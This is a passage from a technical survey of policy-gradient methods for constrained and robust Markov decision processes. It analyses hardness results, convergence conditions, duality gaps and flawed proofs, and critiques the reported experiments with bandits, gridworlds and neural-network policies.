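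These results also show that Theorem 4 cannot be fixed without making it less general. If near-stationary policies were always near-optimal, with a constant that grows only polynomially in the size of the problem, subgradient descent would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The constructions start from a single state and so lack coverage, but Kitamura and colleagues note that mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into the initial distribution preserves the hardness for a smaller ε.

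The 3-SAT constructions need as many environments or cost functions as the formula has clauses. Li proves hardness with only two environments, by a translation from set partition, the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For each number w, the agent chooses left or right and may then face a second choice. Let α be the probability of left at the first choice and β at the second. The expected charges for that number are

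α(w + β) under P_1 and (1 − α)(w + 1 − β) under P_2

Together these come to at least w, with equality only if the agent plays left then right, or right then left, with certainty. The two environments' total costs therefore add up to at least the sum of the list. The worst-case cost falls to half of that sum only if the agent makes a definite choice for every number and the two groups balance. The second choice ensures that randomising raises the combined cost. Without it, an agent that tossed a coin for every number would always split the expected charge equally.

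Li's theorem concerns the exact optimum, and set partition is easy when the numbers are small, so the theorem does not settle whether a nearly optimal policy is hard to find with two environments. The proof of the rectangular result needs many cost functions, so that result does not cover an RCMDP with a single limit.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance, assuming P ≠ NP, but it does not imply that hard instances are common. The constructions above encode logic puzzles in the way the environments share states, and a set of plausible floor conditions for a robot need not have that structure. Even for 3-SAT, solvers routinely handle large formulas from engineering. The proofs also do not apply to special classes of problems, some of which regain gradient dominance, for example when every policy has a unique worst transition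 table.

The local minima are a more direct warning than the hardness result for someone training a policy, because they occur in problems with three or four states. Whether training gets stuck in one depends on where it starts. For a finite set of environments, it takes little compute to train from several starting policies and keep the trained policy with the lowest worst-case cost. In the three-state problem this would probably find the optimum, since training reaches it from policies with a high probability of a_1 in both states. The hardness result implies only that no modest number of restarts can work for every problem.

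Comparing a policy's worst-case cost with a lower bound can sometimes expose a bad result. The best worst-case cost is at least the optimal cost in each environment, which a linear program can compute because each environment is an ordinary MDP or CMDP. In the three-state problem, both environments have an optimal cost of 0.1, so a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.1 is optimal. A worst-case cost of 0.505 is a reason to run the algorithm again. The check is useless on the 3-SAT problems because each clause is easy to satisfy on its own, so the lower bound is always zero.

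## Theorems that restore convergence for robust and adversarial problems

In the three-state trap, two environments tie for worst at the bad policy, and their gradients point in opposite directions. Kitamura and colleagues prove that stationary points are optimal when a problem's structure rules out harmful conflicts of this kind. Their theorem covers ordinary constrained problems and several kinds of unconstrained robust problem. It does not cover most robust problems with constraints on transition-dependent costs, for which the available guarantees either require strong extra assumptions or do not ensure an optimal policy.

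### Two sufficient conditions

Let the uncertainty set contain models, each with its own cost function and transition table. At a policy π, several models may tie for worst. Write J_i, V_i and Q_i for the costs under tied model i, and A_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − Q_i(s, a) for the saving from playing a once. The theorem requires one of two conditions to hold at every policy:

- all the tied models share one transition table, though their cost functions may differ
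- one of the tied models has a Q-function at least as high as all the others', for every state and action.

Under coverage, either condition gives

J_U(π) − J_U(π*) ≤ D · G(π)

Here π* is the robust optimum, and G(π) is the smallest Frank–Wolfe gap among the weighted averages of the tied gradients. The constant D is the same as for an ordinary MDP. The proof for a shared table is as follows.

1. For every tied model, J_i(π) = J_U(π) and J_i(π*) ≤ J_U(π*). The distance from the optimum is therefore at most J_i(π) − J_i(π*) for each i, and at most any weighted average of these differences.
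2. By the performance difference lemma, the average with weights α_i equals (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_i α_i Σ_s d_i*(s) Σ_a π*(a | s) A_i(s, a), where d_i* gives the state frequencies of π* in model i.
3. Since the table is the same in every tied model, so are the frequencies d_i*. The sum over i can then move inside, next to A_i, and what remains is the saving in one ordinary MDP with averaged costs.
4. Ordinary gradient dominance bounds this by D times the Frank–Wolfe gap of the averaged gradient. The weights were arbitrary, so we can choose the ones that give the smallest gap, G(π).

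This proof averages the gradients before picking the best move, whereas the withdrawn epigraph proof picked the best move for each model separately and then averaged. Step 3 fails when the tables differ, because each model then weights the states differently, and an improvement in one model no longer offsets a loss in another in the right proportion.

Suppose instead that model 1 has the dominating Q-function. Then its V is at least as high as every other tied model's in every state. The tied models have equal average costs over the starting states, and every state has positive starting probability, so their V must be equal in every state. Therefore A_i ≥ A_1, so an action that saves something in model 1 saves at least as much in every tied model. No weighted average of the gradients can cancel this improvement.

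Both conditions fail at the always-a_2 policy in the three-state trap. The tables P_1 and P_2 tie at this policy. Playing a_2 in s_1 has a Q-value of 0.9 under P_1 and 0 under P_2, while playing it in s_2 has a Q-value of 0 under P_1 and 0.9 under P_2.

Conflict between costs is harmless when the table is shared. For example, suppose an agent picks one of two actions and the adversary decides which of them costs 1. The two gradients cancel when the agent picks each action with equal probability, and this policy is optimal, with a worst-case cost of 0.5.

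Subgradient descent reaches near-stationary policies, so under either condition the best policy in a run of T steps has an error of order T^(−1/4). Reaching error ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps, compared with ε⁻¹ for ordinary MDPs. For three states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a smallest starting probability of 0.1, the formula gives about 4 × 10³⁰ steps for ε = 0.1. Kitamura and colleagues do not establish whether ε⁻⁴ is the true rate.

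### Which robust problems qualify

The shared-table condition holds whenever the designer knows the transitions but not the costs. These problems are equivalent to those with a convex objective on the occupancy measure, because a convex function is the maximum of its tangent planes, each of which acts as a cost function. The theorem therefore covers exploration and imitation objectives, including nonsmooth ones. Unless P = NP, the theorem cannot extend to convex objectives with sa-rectangular uncertainty in the transitions, because these objectives include the maximum of several costs.

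With uncertain transitions, one can force the worst table to be unique by making the adversary pay for departing from a nominal table P_0. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a charge of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over actions. If the adversary may choose any next-state distribution, its best choice is

P(s′ | s, a) ∝ P_0(s′ | s, a) · exp(π(a | s) γ V(s′)/τ)

Suppose an agent always plays an action that leads to a state of value 10 with nominal probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state of value 0. With γ = 0.9, the adversary raises this probability to 0.23 at τ = 9 and to 0.69 at τ = 3.

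A squared penalty, (τ/2)‖P − P_0‖², makes the worst-case transition table unique even for convex sets that are not rectangular, if τ is large enough. However, the penalised cost can fall below the true worst case by up to τ/2 times the largest squared distance from P_0. An accurate estimate of the worst case therefore requires a small τ, which may be too small to guarantee uniqueness.

Li proves that if a finite set of transition tables with one cost function has a unique worst table at every policy, the same table is worst for all policies, so the problem is an ordinary MDP. If different tables were worst for different policies, moving continuously from one such policy to another would pass through a policy where tables tie. Li adds that uniqueness is hard to verify for general infinite sets.

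The dominating-Q condition covers sa-rectangular sets, and Kitamura and colleagues extend it to r-rectangular ones, in which

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) w_i(s′)

The designer knows the weights φ_i, and the adversary picks each distribution w_i from its own set. For a warehouse robot, one w_i could describe where the robot ends up when its wheels grip and another where it ends up when they slip, with φ_i(s, a) giving the chance of each case. The adversary's best choice of each w_i maximises the expected worst-case value of the next state. Because the φ_i are non-negative, the same w_i give the highest Q-value for every state and action.

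These rectangular results concern a single cost and do not extend to several cost functions, for which the problem is NP-hard.

### The epigraph form for ordinary CMDPs

The erratum to the epigraph paper withdrew a claim about uncertain environments, but the method is sound for an ordinary CMDP with any number of constraints. Subtracting (1 − γ)b_i from the per-step cost c_i lowers its discounted total by exactly b_i, so J_i − b_i is the expected discounted total of the shifted cost. The largest violation, Δ(π), is then the worst-case cost against an adversary who knows the transition table and picks one of m + 1 cost functions. Models that tie for the worst case share the same transition table, so under coverage every stationary point of Δ is a global minimum.

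The bisection also needs a tolerance when the solver is inexact. Suppose subgradient descent finds a policy whose Δ is within e of the minimum, and we accept a target b_0 whenever this policy has Δ ≤ e.

- If b_0 is at least the constrained optimum J_0*, the smallest Δ is at most zero, so we accept. The lower end of the interval therefore never rises above J_0*.
- When the interval is no wider than e, its upper end is at most J_0* + e. The policy accepted there has J_0 ≤ J_0* + 2e and exceeds each limit by at most e.

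If the bisection never accepts a target, we run the solver once with the target set to the highest possible cost, H = 1/(1 − γ), which every feasible policy meets. For γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, ten halvings are enough. Each halving takes on the order of e⁻⁴ gradient steps.

The method produces a single policy without capping a multiplier or estimating the margin ξ. However, its guarantee has a slower rate than NPG-PD's, requires a coverage assumption and contains very large constants.

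The derivation also works when the costs in the limits are uncertain but the transitions are known. Regularising the adversary does not extend the derivation to uncertain transitions, because the penalty makes the worst-case transition table unique for each cost, but the tables for the objective and for a limit can still differ. When a limit binds, the target and the limit tie at the optimum, so both tables enter Δ.

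### The unsettled s-rectangular case

Kitamura and colleagues list s-rectangular sets as an open problem and conjecture that stationary points are optimal there. Their evidence includes an example that satisfies neither condition but still has the dominance property. In it, an agent can stay in a zero-cost state or fall into an absorbing state that costs 1 per step. Action a_1 stays and a_2 falls under P_1, while a_1 falls and a_2 stays under P_2. The worst-case cost is lowest when the agent plays each action half the time. Only at this optimum do P_1 and P_2 give equal costs with gradients that cancel.

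Li had sketched a proof for convex and compact s-rectangular sets in November 2025, but Kitamura and colleagues do not discuss it. The sketch replaces each state's uncertainty set with a slightly smaller, strictly convex set inside it. Dynamic programming should then give a unique worst table, which restores gradient dominance. Gradient dominance would carry over to the original sets as the smaller ones grow back to them.

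The example above shows that this sketch needs another step. If the adversary can also mix P_1 and P_2, with weight w on P_1, the set becomes convex. When the agent plays a_1 with probability 1/2, it stays with probability w/2 + (1 − w)/2 = 1/2 for every w. All the mixtures therefore tie, even if we shrink the range of w from [0, 1] to a slightly shorter interval. Strict convexity gives a unique worst case only when the adversary's choice affects its objective, and under some policies it doesn't. The example has the dominance property, so it refutes the uniqueness step but not the conjecture.

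The question matters for gradient methods in particular because dynamic programming already solves s-rectangular problems efficiently. Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (November 2026) approach rectangular problems through fixed-point algorithms, duality and game theory, and none of the section headings concerns policy gradients.

### One adversary for the whole Lagrangian

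The early algorithms for robust constrained problems use a single worst-case table at each step, although the objective and the constraint may have different worst-case tables. Suppose, for example, that a warehouse robot accepts a job with probability p and otherwise stays idle at no cost. The job has an objective cost of −1. In a crowded warehouse the job takes longer, which adds 0.5 to the objective cost. On a slippery floor the robot collides, which has a constraint cost of 1. The limit on the constraint cost is 0.5. The uncertainty affects only one action, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

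The worst cases are J_0 = −0.5p, in the crowded warehouse, and J_1 = p, on the slippery floor. The best policy that stays within the limit in both environments is p = 0.5, which has a worst-case objective cost of −0.25.

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) proposed the robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG). *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) describes the algorithm as taking gradient steps on the Lagrangian in one table, the worst either for the reward or for the constraint cost. With the worst table for the reward, the robot trains only in the crowded warehouse, never sees a collision and learns p = 1. With the worst table for the constraint, the optimum is p = 0.5, but the objective appears to be −0.5 instead of −0.25. Bossens reports that a version with Lyapunov-based reward shaping converges to a local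 optimum, which is weaker than solving the robust problem.

Bossens instead computes the table that is worst for the Lagrangian as a whole. In a second algorithm, Adversarial RCPG, the adversary is a trained policy that chooses next states. It starts from the nominal table and takes gradient steps against the agent, with its own multiplier to keep it within an allowed distance of that table. Bossens proves gradient formulas for the agent and the adversary. These establish that each player follows the gradient of the intended Lagrangian, but not where training ends.

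Kitamura and colleagues' theorem fills part of this gap when the multiplier λ is fixed. If a single adversary maximises the combined cost c_0 + λc_1, the problem is an ordinary robust MDP with one cost. A policy that is a stationary point of this Lagrangian therefore minimises it, given sa-rectangular uncertainty sets, coverage and exact gradients.

The multiplier is the weak point. Its update uses the constraint cost in the table that is worst for the Lagrangian. In the job example, the Lagrangian with a single adversary is

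−0.5λ + p · max(−0.5, −1 + λ)

When λ is below 0.5, the crowded warehouse is the worst case. The constraint cost there is zero, so λ falls to zero while p rises to 1. Training then stops at a fixed point where the robot exceeds its limit by 0.5 on the slippery floor.

The failure comes from a duality gap. For rectangular sets, we can swap the minimum over policies and the maximum over tables at each λ. The best value over all multipliers is therefore the highest optimal cost among the ordinary CMDPs, one for each table. In the job example this is −0.5, because a robot that knew the floor was slippery would choose p = 0.5 and one that knew the warehouse was crowded would choose p = 1. The true robust optimum is −0.25, because one policy must work in both environments. The gap also explains why the policy update can be easy even though the robust problem is NP-hard. The update correctly minimises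 the Lagrangian, but the Lagrangian's best value can lie below the optimal cost of the robust problem.

### Separate adversaries and duality

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) use a primal-dual method for the problem in which every cost has its own worst case, but they report no bound on how many iterations it needs to reach an optimal policy. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the finding that strong duality can fail even when some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin.

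In the job example, separate adversaries give the Lagrangian −0.5p + λ(p − 0.5), and λ = 0.5 closes the duality gap. In general, such a bound would need both a zero duality gap and a way to minimise the Lagrangian at each λ, and either can fail without the other. In the four-state example, policy gradient can get stuck even at the best multiplier.

Ganguly and colleagues also describe a primal-dual method that obtains strong duality by choosing randomly among the policies learned so far. This helps because a mixture's expected cost in each environment is linear in the mixing weights, so the worst-case cost is convex in them. But to find new policies to add to the mixture, the learner must still minimise a weighted sum of costs from several transition tables, and gradient dominance does not apply to that sum. They report no iteration bound for this method either.

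### Methods without multipliers

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* (2025), or RRPO, avoids duality. Ganguly and colleagues treat it as a robust version of CRPO, which switches between objective steps and constraint steps. If there is only one constraint, the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, coverage holds, and a feasible policy exists, then the constraint steps cannot get stuck at a policy that violates the constraint, because the robust constraint cost on its own satisfies the dominating-Q condition. This argument fails with several constraints, and deciding whether a feasible policy exists is then NP-hard.

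CRPO's convergence proof does not carry over directly to robust problems, even with one constraint. The proof tracks the divergence from π* to the current policy, weighting each state by how often π* visits it. In a robust problem, these weights depend on the current worst-case transition table. When the table changes, so does the tracked quantity, and its reductions no longer add up to a bounded total. Ganguly and colleagues argue that robust CRPO may have no finite-time guarantee even with finitely many states. Kitamura and colleagues classify RRPO's setting as NP-hard, so any polynomial guarantee for it must exclude some problems, unless P = NP.

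Ganguly and colleagues' own method, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), minimises a single surrogate:

max{ J_{0,U}(π)/λ, max over n of (J_{n,U}(π) − b_n + ξ) }

The objective is non-negative and λ is a large fixed number, so a clear constraint violation outweighs the objective. At each iteration, the method finds the largest term and its worst table, then takes a natural gradient step on that term alone. It returns the iterate with the lowest surrogate value and, unlike EpiRC-PGS, needs no bisection.

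Their main theorem promises a policy within ε of the optimal objective and with no violation after on the order of

|S| log|A| / (ε²ξ²(1 − γ)²(1 − β)²)

iterations. Ganguly and colleagues present this as an improvement on the ε⁻⁴ rate of EpiRC-PGS, but that rate belongs to the corollary that the erratum withdrew. The theorem depends on three assumptions, each more restrictive than it looks.

**The optimum has slack.** This assumption requires the optimal policy to satisfy every limit with margin ξ, whereas Slater's condition requires only that some policy does. Sufficiently small changes to such an optimum break no limit, so it is a local minimum of J_{0,U} even when the limits are ignored. For sa-rectangular sets with coverage, Kitamura and colleagues' theorem implies that it is also a global minimum. The result therefore covers only problems in which the limits do not raise the optimal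 cost, though they may still rule out some equally good policies. It does not cover the job example, whose optimum meets the limit exactly.

A second theorem drops the margin by setting ξ = 0 and λ = 2H/ε. It allows violations of up to ε and needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ iterations. This version is relevant when a limit binds, but it still needs the other two assumptions.

The convergence proof assumes a weak adversary. For some β below 1, every transition table P in the set must satisfy γP(s′ | s, a) ≤ βP_0(s′ | s, a), where P_0 is the nominal table. The adversary can therefore raise a transition probability only by a factor of less than 1/γ, or about 11% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. Doubling a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 violates the assumption at γ = 0.9, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence of (0.8, 0.2) from (0.9, 0.1) is only 0.044. With this assumption, states can be weighted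 by their frequencies under the nominal table throughout the proof, so the reductions in divergence add up again.

This assumption also excludes the problems used in the NP-hardness proof. There, the adversary can send the agent to any clause state with certainty. To satisfy the assumption at γ = 0.9, the nominal table would have to give each clause state a probability above 0.9, which is impossible with two or more clauses. The slack assumption alone would not exclude these problems, because raising their limits by 0.18, half the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, would give every satisfiable problem slack and leave every unsatisfiable one infeasible.

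The last assumption is that a single policy minimises the surrogate from every starting state. This can fail in an ordinary CMDP. One example is the one-state problem with objective cost 1 − p, constraint cost p and a limit of 0.5, preceded by a corridor that takes one step to cross. With λ = 20 and ξ = 0, the best p is 0.524 for an agent that starts at the decision. For an agent that starts in the corridor with γ = 0.9, discounting shrinks both costs by 10% but leaves the limit unchanged, so the best p is 0.577.

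An earlier version of the paper did not include this assumption. Its proof wrongly inferred that a policy with a higher average cost over the starting states also has a higher cost from every state. The new assumption compares policies state by state, but it compares the largest term of the surrogate, whereas the earlier proof works with one cost at a time. A policy with a higher maximum may still have a lower value of that cost from some states. Repairing the earlier proof would therefore require an extra condition, for example that the same cost is the largest from every state.

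### Adversaries that act during the episode

Li contrasts the static formulation used so far with a dynamic one, in which an adversary chooses transitions as the episode unfolds. Dynamic programming then works for any uncertainty set, because the adversary's choice in one state no longer restricts its choice in another. Grand-Clément's notes connect these problems to stochastic games, in which two players act in a shared environment.

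A stronger adversary can make training easier. If the adversary in the three-state trap can switch between P_1 and P_2 at every step, an agent that always plays a_2 goes to the costly state s_+ from both s_1 and s_2. It then incurs a cost every second step, and its expected cost rises from 0.505 to 4.79. But playing a_1 delays the next cost in both states, so a small move towards a_1 lowers the expected cost, and the policy is no longer a stationary point. If the agent plays a_1 with the same probability in s_1 and s_2, the expected cost falls steadily from 4.79 to the optimum of 0.1 as this probability rises from 0 to 1.

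A policy that meets a limit against the switching adversary also meets it in every fixed environment, so training against this adversary is a safe approximation. It can be too cautious, because a limit that some policy meets in every fixed environment may be impossible to meet when the environment can switch. With several limits, the worst-case switching strategy may also differ between costs, so the difficulty with separate worst cases remains.

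### Limits that relax at a price

A designer may not know in advance which limits are achievable. Resilient constrained learning, which Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon proposed in 2023 and Ding and colleagues later carried over to reinforcement learning, lets the learner loosen a limit by u and pay a price h(u) for doing so. With one limit and a quadratic price, the task is to minimise

J_0(π) + (α/2)u² subject to J_1(π) ≤ b_1 + u and u ≥ 0

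The optimal u is the policy's excess over the original limit, so the problem is equivalent to penalizing the square of that excess. In the one-state problem with α = 10, the solution is p = 0.6, which would violate a strict limit by 0.1 but is the intended compromise here. The optimal multiplier is the marginal penalty αu, which stays finite even when no policy meets the original limit.

In one fixed environment, the relaxed objective is a convex function of the occupancy measure, so the shared-table theorem applies, and every stationary point is optimal if the coverage condition holds.

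Relaxation does not remove the traps in robust problems. In the four-state example, always playing a_2 has worst-case costs of 9.75 for the objective and 9.125 for the constraint, and no policy has a lower constraint cost. With a limit of 8.125, the strict problem is infeasible. With a price of u²/2, the relaxed objective is

F(π) = J_{0,U}(π) + ½(J_{1,U}(π) − 8.125)²

Always playing a_2 gives F = 10.25, and always playing a_1 gives 8.76. Since ½y² ≥ y − ½, with equality at y = 1, F is at least the λ = 1 Lagrangian minus a constant, with equality at the always-a_2 policy. Apart from actions that have no effect, that policy is a strict local minimum of the Lagrangian and therefore of F. A learner that starts nearby would incur the penalty for relaxing the limit and still end up at the worse policy.

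## Experiments on small problems with a known optimum

On a problem with a few dozen states, a researcher can compute every expected cost and gradient exactly, so sampling noise cannot explain a bad run. In a CMDP, solving the linear program over occupancy measures also gives an optimal policy to compare against. The learned policy's distance from this optimum settles at a positive value if training stalls and keeps rising and falling if training cycles. Robust problems have no such linear program, and the best achievable cost may be unknown even with five states.

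### Cycling in a two-armed bandit

In their October 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues test NPG-PD on a two-action bandit, a problem with one state. The first action gives a reward of 1. The second gives a constraint reward of 1, and the expected constraint reward must be at least 0.7. If p is the probability of the first action, this is the earlier one-state problem with its limit lowered to 0.3, so the optimum is p = 0.3. The policy keeps oscillating over the 1,000-step run, which uses the step sizes from the theorem on averaged policies, about 1.39 for the policy and 0.063 for the multiplier.

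Under the update rules, starting from p = 1/2 and λ = 0, p passes 0.99 within four steps and stays above it until the multiplier λ reaches about 2. Then p drops almost to zero and stays there for about 110 steps while λ comes back down. The cycle repeats roughly every 165 steps, and the policy exceeds its limit for about 50 of those steps, by as much as 0.7. The average excess over the whole run is still at most about 0.03, well inside the theorem's bound of 0.25, even though nearly all of the policies are close to p = 0 or p = 1.

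Lu and colleagues compare this with their own method, which runs dual descent on a smoothed problem and takes one policy step per multiplier update. They use a multiplier step size of 0.01, set both regularisation weights to 0.01, and make 950 updates, followed by 50 policy steps at the final multiplier. They report convergence to zero optimality gap and zero violation, but the regularised fixed point is slightly over the limit, at p ≈ 0.31. An error that small would be hard to see next to NPG-PD's swings.

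### Cliff world and deep sea treasure

Problems with many states are a harder test of the new methods than a bandit. Both papers by Lu and colleagues use a constrained cliff world with 21 states and four actions, in which an agent walks past a chasm to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The agent collects a constraint reward of 1 everywhere except in the chasm and at the goal, so the constraint limits both how readily it may go to the goal and how often it may fall.

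In the May 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues find that NPG-PD oscillates here too, while an augmented Lagrangian method converges smoothly. They then compare several last-iterate methods, using a grid search to select the run of each method with the smallest optimality gap among those whose final policy violates the limit by at most 0.001. The augmented Lagrangian method, RPG-PD and the dual descent method of Ying and colleagues approached the optimum without noticeable oscillation. ReLOAD oscillated rapidly at first and converged later. The method of Müller and colleagues never reached the optimum, but this does not contradict its theorem, which covers only problems with a fixed number of steps per episode.

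With this way of choosing settings, a run that is still cycling can qualify if it happens to stop near the optimum, so the full training curves are a better guide than the final values.

The October paper repeats the comparison with the new dual descent method and adds a second environment, deep sea treasure, with 25 states, two actions and γ = 0.9. The agent moves down one row per step, must keep right to reach the treasure, and earns no constraint reward on two landmines. The limit requires a total constraint reward of 9.99 out of a possible 10. Lu and colleagues report that their method converges steadily in both environments. Each method was allowed about 1,000 policy updates. The grid search covered 75 settings for RPG-PD and only four for the new method, so a larger search does not explain the new method's result, but its regularisation weights, fixed at 0.0001, may reflect earlier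 tuning.

These runs leave the new theorem largely untested. Its main advance is to drop the coverage assumption, but in both environments episodes start uniformly over all states, so coverage holds. The theorem's rate also relies on the quadratic term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. Even at the largest step size in the search, 0.1, that term shrinks the multiplier by less than 1% over 950 updates. The entropy term alone probably made the dual problem curved enough for the runs to converge.

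The May paper also tests log-linear policies on the cliff world, with 60 features for 84 state-action pairs. The augmented Lagrangian method reached the optimum, while ReLOAD and the log-linear version of RPG-PD did poorly. PPO-Lag, which combines the policy gradient algorithm PPO with an adaptive multiplier, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian method but has no convergence guarantee.

The augmented Lagrangian method did better than RPG-PD, which the theorems do not predict. For an accuracy of 0.1, the theorem for the augmented Lagrangian method requires an approximation error of order 10⁻¹⁶, and the theorem for RPG-PD requires 10⁻⁸, though the two measure the error differently.

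### Step sizes and regularisation in a random CMDP

The optimistic method OPG-PD did best in the experiments of Ding and colleagues, but neither cliff-world comparison includes it. Ding and colleagues generated a random CMDP with γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, utilities between −1 and 1, a uniform starting distribution, and an optimal reward of 8.16. All methods used a step size of 0.1, and RPG-PD used a regularisation weight τ of 0.08.

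| Method | Oscillation | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Persists | Violates the limit |
| PID Lagrangian | Almost none | Far from optimal |
| CRPO | Mild | Cautious, with a lower reward than OPG-PD |
| RPG-PD | Damped after the start | Within the limit, reward slightly below 8.16 |
| OPG-PD | Almost none | Within the limit, reward 8.16 |

The PID Lagrangian method (Stooke et al., 2020) sets the multiplier from the current constraint violation, its running total and its rate of change. This removed the oscillation but left the policy far from the optimum. If the optimum had not been known, the smooth curve could easily have been mistaken for success.

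Ding and colleagues also varied τ. At a step size of 0.1, RPG-PD damped its oscillations for τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05 but kept oscillating for τ = 0.01. This pattern matches the threshold from the one-state problem, a step size of about 8τ, although the exact value depends on the problem. Lowering the step size to 0.01 made the oscillations at τ = 0.01 less frequent and gave the best reward of the three settings, but slowed training.

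For each τ, the distance to the optimal policy fell and then levelled off. Ding and colleagues take this to verify their sublinear convergence theorem, and conjecture that the rate cannot be improved without a new algorithm. The plots don't support that much, because with τ fixed, regularisation keeps the policy a certain distance from the true optimum, and the curve would flatten whatever the rate. Testing the ε⁻⁶ rate would require shrinking τ and the step size together as the target accuracy tightens.

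The evidence for OPG-PD's linear convergence is more direct. On a logarithmic scale, its distance to the optimal policy falls in a straight line at step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, fastest at 0.2. The optimality gap and the constraint violation also shrink, with some oscillation. When Ding and colleagues replaced the projected policy step with a multiplicative one, convergence was slower than linear, and ReLOAD behaved similarly.

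None of the OPG-PD runs meets the conditions of the theorem it is meant to verify. The theorem allows a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/(4|A|), which at γ = 0.9 is 0.000125 for two actions and smaller for more actions. The smallest step size in the experiment is at least 400 times larger. The result suggests that the theorem's condition is much stricter than necessary, at least for this problem. The main RPG-PD runs also violate the step-size condition of their theorem, which allows at most 0.05 at γ = 0.9 even with the largest possible margin in Slater's condition.

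Ding and colleagues also tightened the limit by 0.1 during training. RPG-PD and OPG-PD then settled strictly within the original limit, in line with the paper's theory of zero violation.

### EpiRC-PGS on random robust problems

Kitamura and colleagues tested EpiRC-PGS, their bisection method for robust constrained problems, in three settings, each with five limits. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

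| Setting | States, actions | γ | Policy steps per subproblem | Policy step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random transition tables | 7, 4 | 0.995 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| KL set around one random table | 5, 3 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| One random table (CMDP) | 7, 4 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |

The randomly drawn transition distributions put most of their weight on a few next states. Each cost was 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, and the limits were set so that a feasible policy existed.

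In the KL setting, the adversary may move each next-state distribution a limited Kullback–Leibler distance from the nominal one. The exact worst case takes a lot of computation to find, so Kitamura and colleagues multiply each nominal probability by exp(V(s′)/2), where V(s′) is the expected cost from next state s′, and rescale. If one next state's expected cost is 10 higher than another's, on a scale that goes up to 100, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 148. The distance this moves a distribution depends on V, so the adversary's effective limit varies between states and policies.

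The baseline is a Lagrangian method. It nearly solves the problem for fixed multipliers, using as many policy steps as EpiRC-PGS, and then moves each multiplier by 0.01 times the excess. Kitamura and colleagues chose 0.01 from three candidates. They also evaluated the average of the baseline's action probabilities and, in the CMDP, the average of its occupancy measures.

EpiRC-PGS quickly found a feasible policy with a low objective cost in all three settings. With five environments, averaging the baseline's action probabilities did not give a feasible policy. In the KL setting, the baseline's unaveraged policies did not become feasible. In the CMDP, EpiRC-PGS and the averaged occupancy measures came close to the linear program's optimum, but the averaged action probabilities did not.

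The CMDP comparison between the two averages is the cleanest result, because both come from the same training run and differ only in what is averaged. The result agrees with the theory, which covers averaged occupancy measures but not averaged action tables. Kitamura and colleagues report that three earlier papers, by Miryoosefi and colleagues, Le and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, overlooked this difference. The proofs in those three papers treat the cost of the averaged action table as equal to the average of the policies' costs.

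EpiRC-PGS's success in the CMDP agrees with the theorem that every stationary point of the largest violation is optimal when there is one transition table and coverage holds. Coverage holds here, but sometimes barely, because under the experiment's starting distributions roughly a third of seven-state problems have a state with starting probability below 0.001. In those problems, the theorem bounds the distance from the optimum by the Frank–Wolfe gap times a factor that can exceed 100,000, so it guarantees little about a run of 10,000 steps.

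The robust results are harder to interpret because Kitamura and colleagues report the true optimum only for the CMDP. They present these results as evidence that EpiRC-PGS finds near-optimal policies, but they measure the objective relative to the uniform policy. This comparison shows that the trained policy is useful, but not how much better another policy could be. Solving the CMDP for each of the five environments would have given a lower bound on the optimal cost.

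The baseline's failures also have several possible causes. Policy gradient may have stopped at a bad local minimum of the Lagrangian, as in the four-state example, or the problem may have had a duality gap. The failures may also be unrelated to robustness, since solving the problem for fixed multipliers can make the policy jump back and forth across the constraint limit even in a single environment. Restarting the baseline from several policies at the same multipliers would have helped distinguish these explanations.

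### Why the experiments did not expose the error

Kitamura and colleagues later withdrew the guarantee for EpiRC-PGS because its proof wrongly ruled out bad local minima. The experiments are still valid, since a method can work on most problems without working on all of them. Bad local minima may be rare in random problems like these. The five environments differ only in their transitions, so choosing a zero-cost action reduces the immediate cost in all of them. In the three-state trap, by contrast, the agent's choices affect only where it goes next, and a change that helps in one environment does more harm in the other.

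EpiRC-PGS also starts each subproblem from the policy it found for the previous one. This saves time when that policy is good, but a run that gets stuck at a bad policy carries it into every later subproblem.

Ten seeds cannot rule out fairly common failures. If each seed drew a new problem and the method got stuck on one problem in five, the chance that all ten runs succeed would still be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Averaging the curves can also hide a single stuck run and flatten oscillations that are out of phase.

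A constructed problem is a better way to look for suboptimal policies where gradient methods get stuck. Kitamura and colleagues plotted the Lagrangian over all policies for the four-state example with γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.09, and the plot shows gradients leading to the bad local minimum. Its value is only about 0.05 above that of always playing a_1, so one could easily miss it in a plot of training costs alone.

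## Experiments with neural-network policies

Experiments with neural-network policies have no known optimum to compare against, because nobody can compute the optimal policy for tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid with 376 sensor readings. Researchers rank algorithms by return, the total reward per episode, and check whether the average constraint cost stays within its limit. The algorithms differ mainly in how they combine the gradients of the objective and the constraint.

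### Learned multipliers

PPO-Lagrangian is the basic primal-dual loop with a neural network as the policy. It updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of episodes and ignores any further gain once an action's probability has changed by more than about 10% to 30%. Separate networks, called critics, predict future reward and future cost. The algorithm scores each action by its predicted effect on reward minus λ times its predicted effect on cost, and updates λ after each batch.

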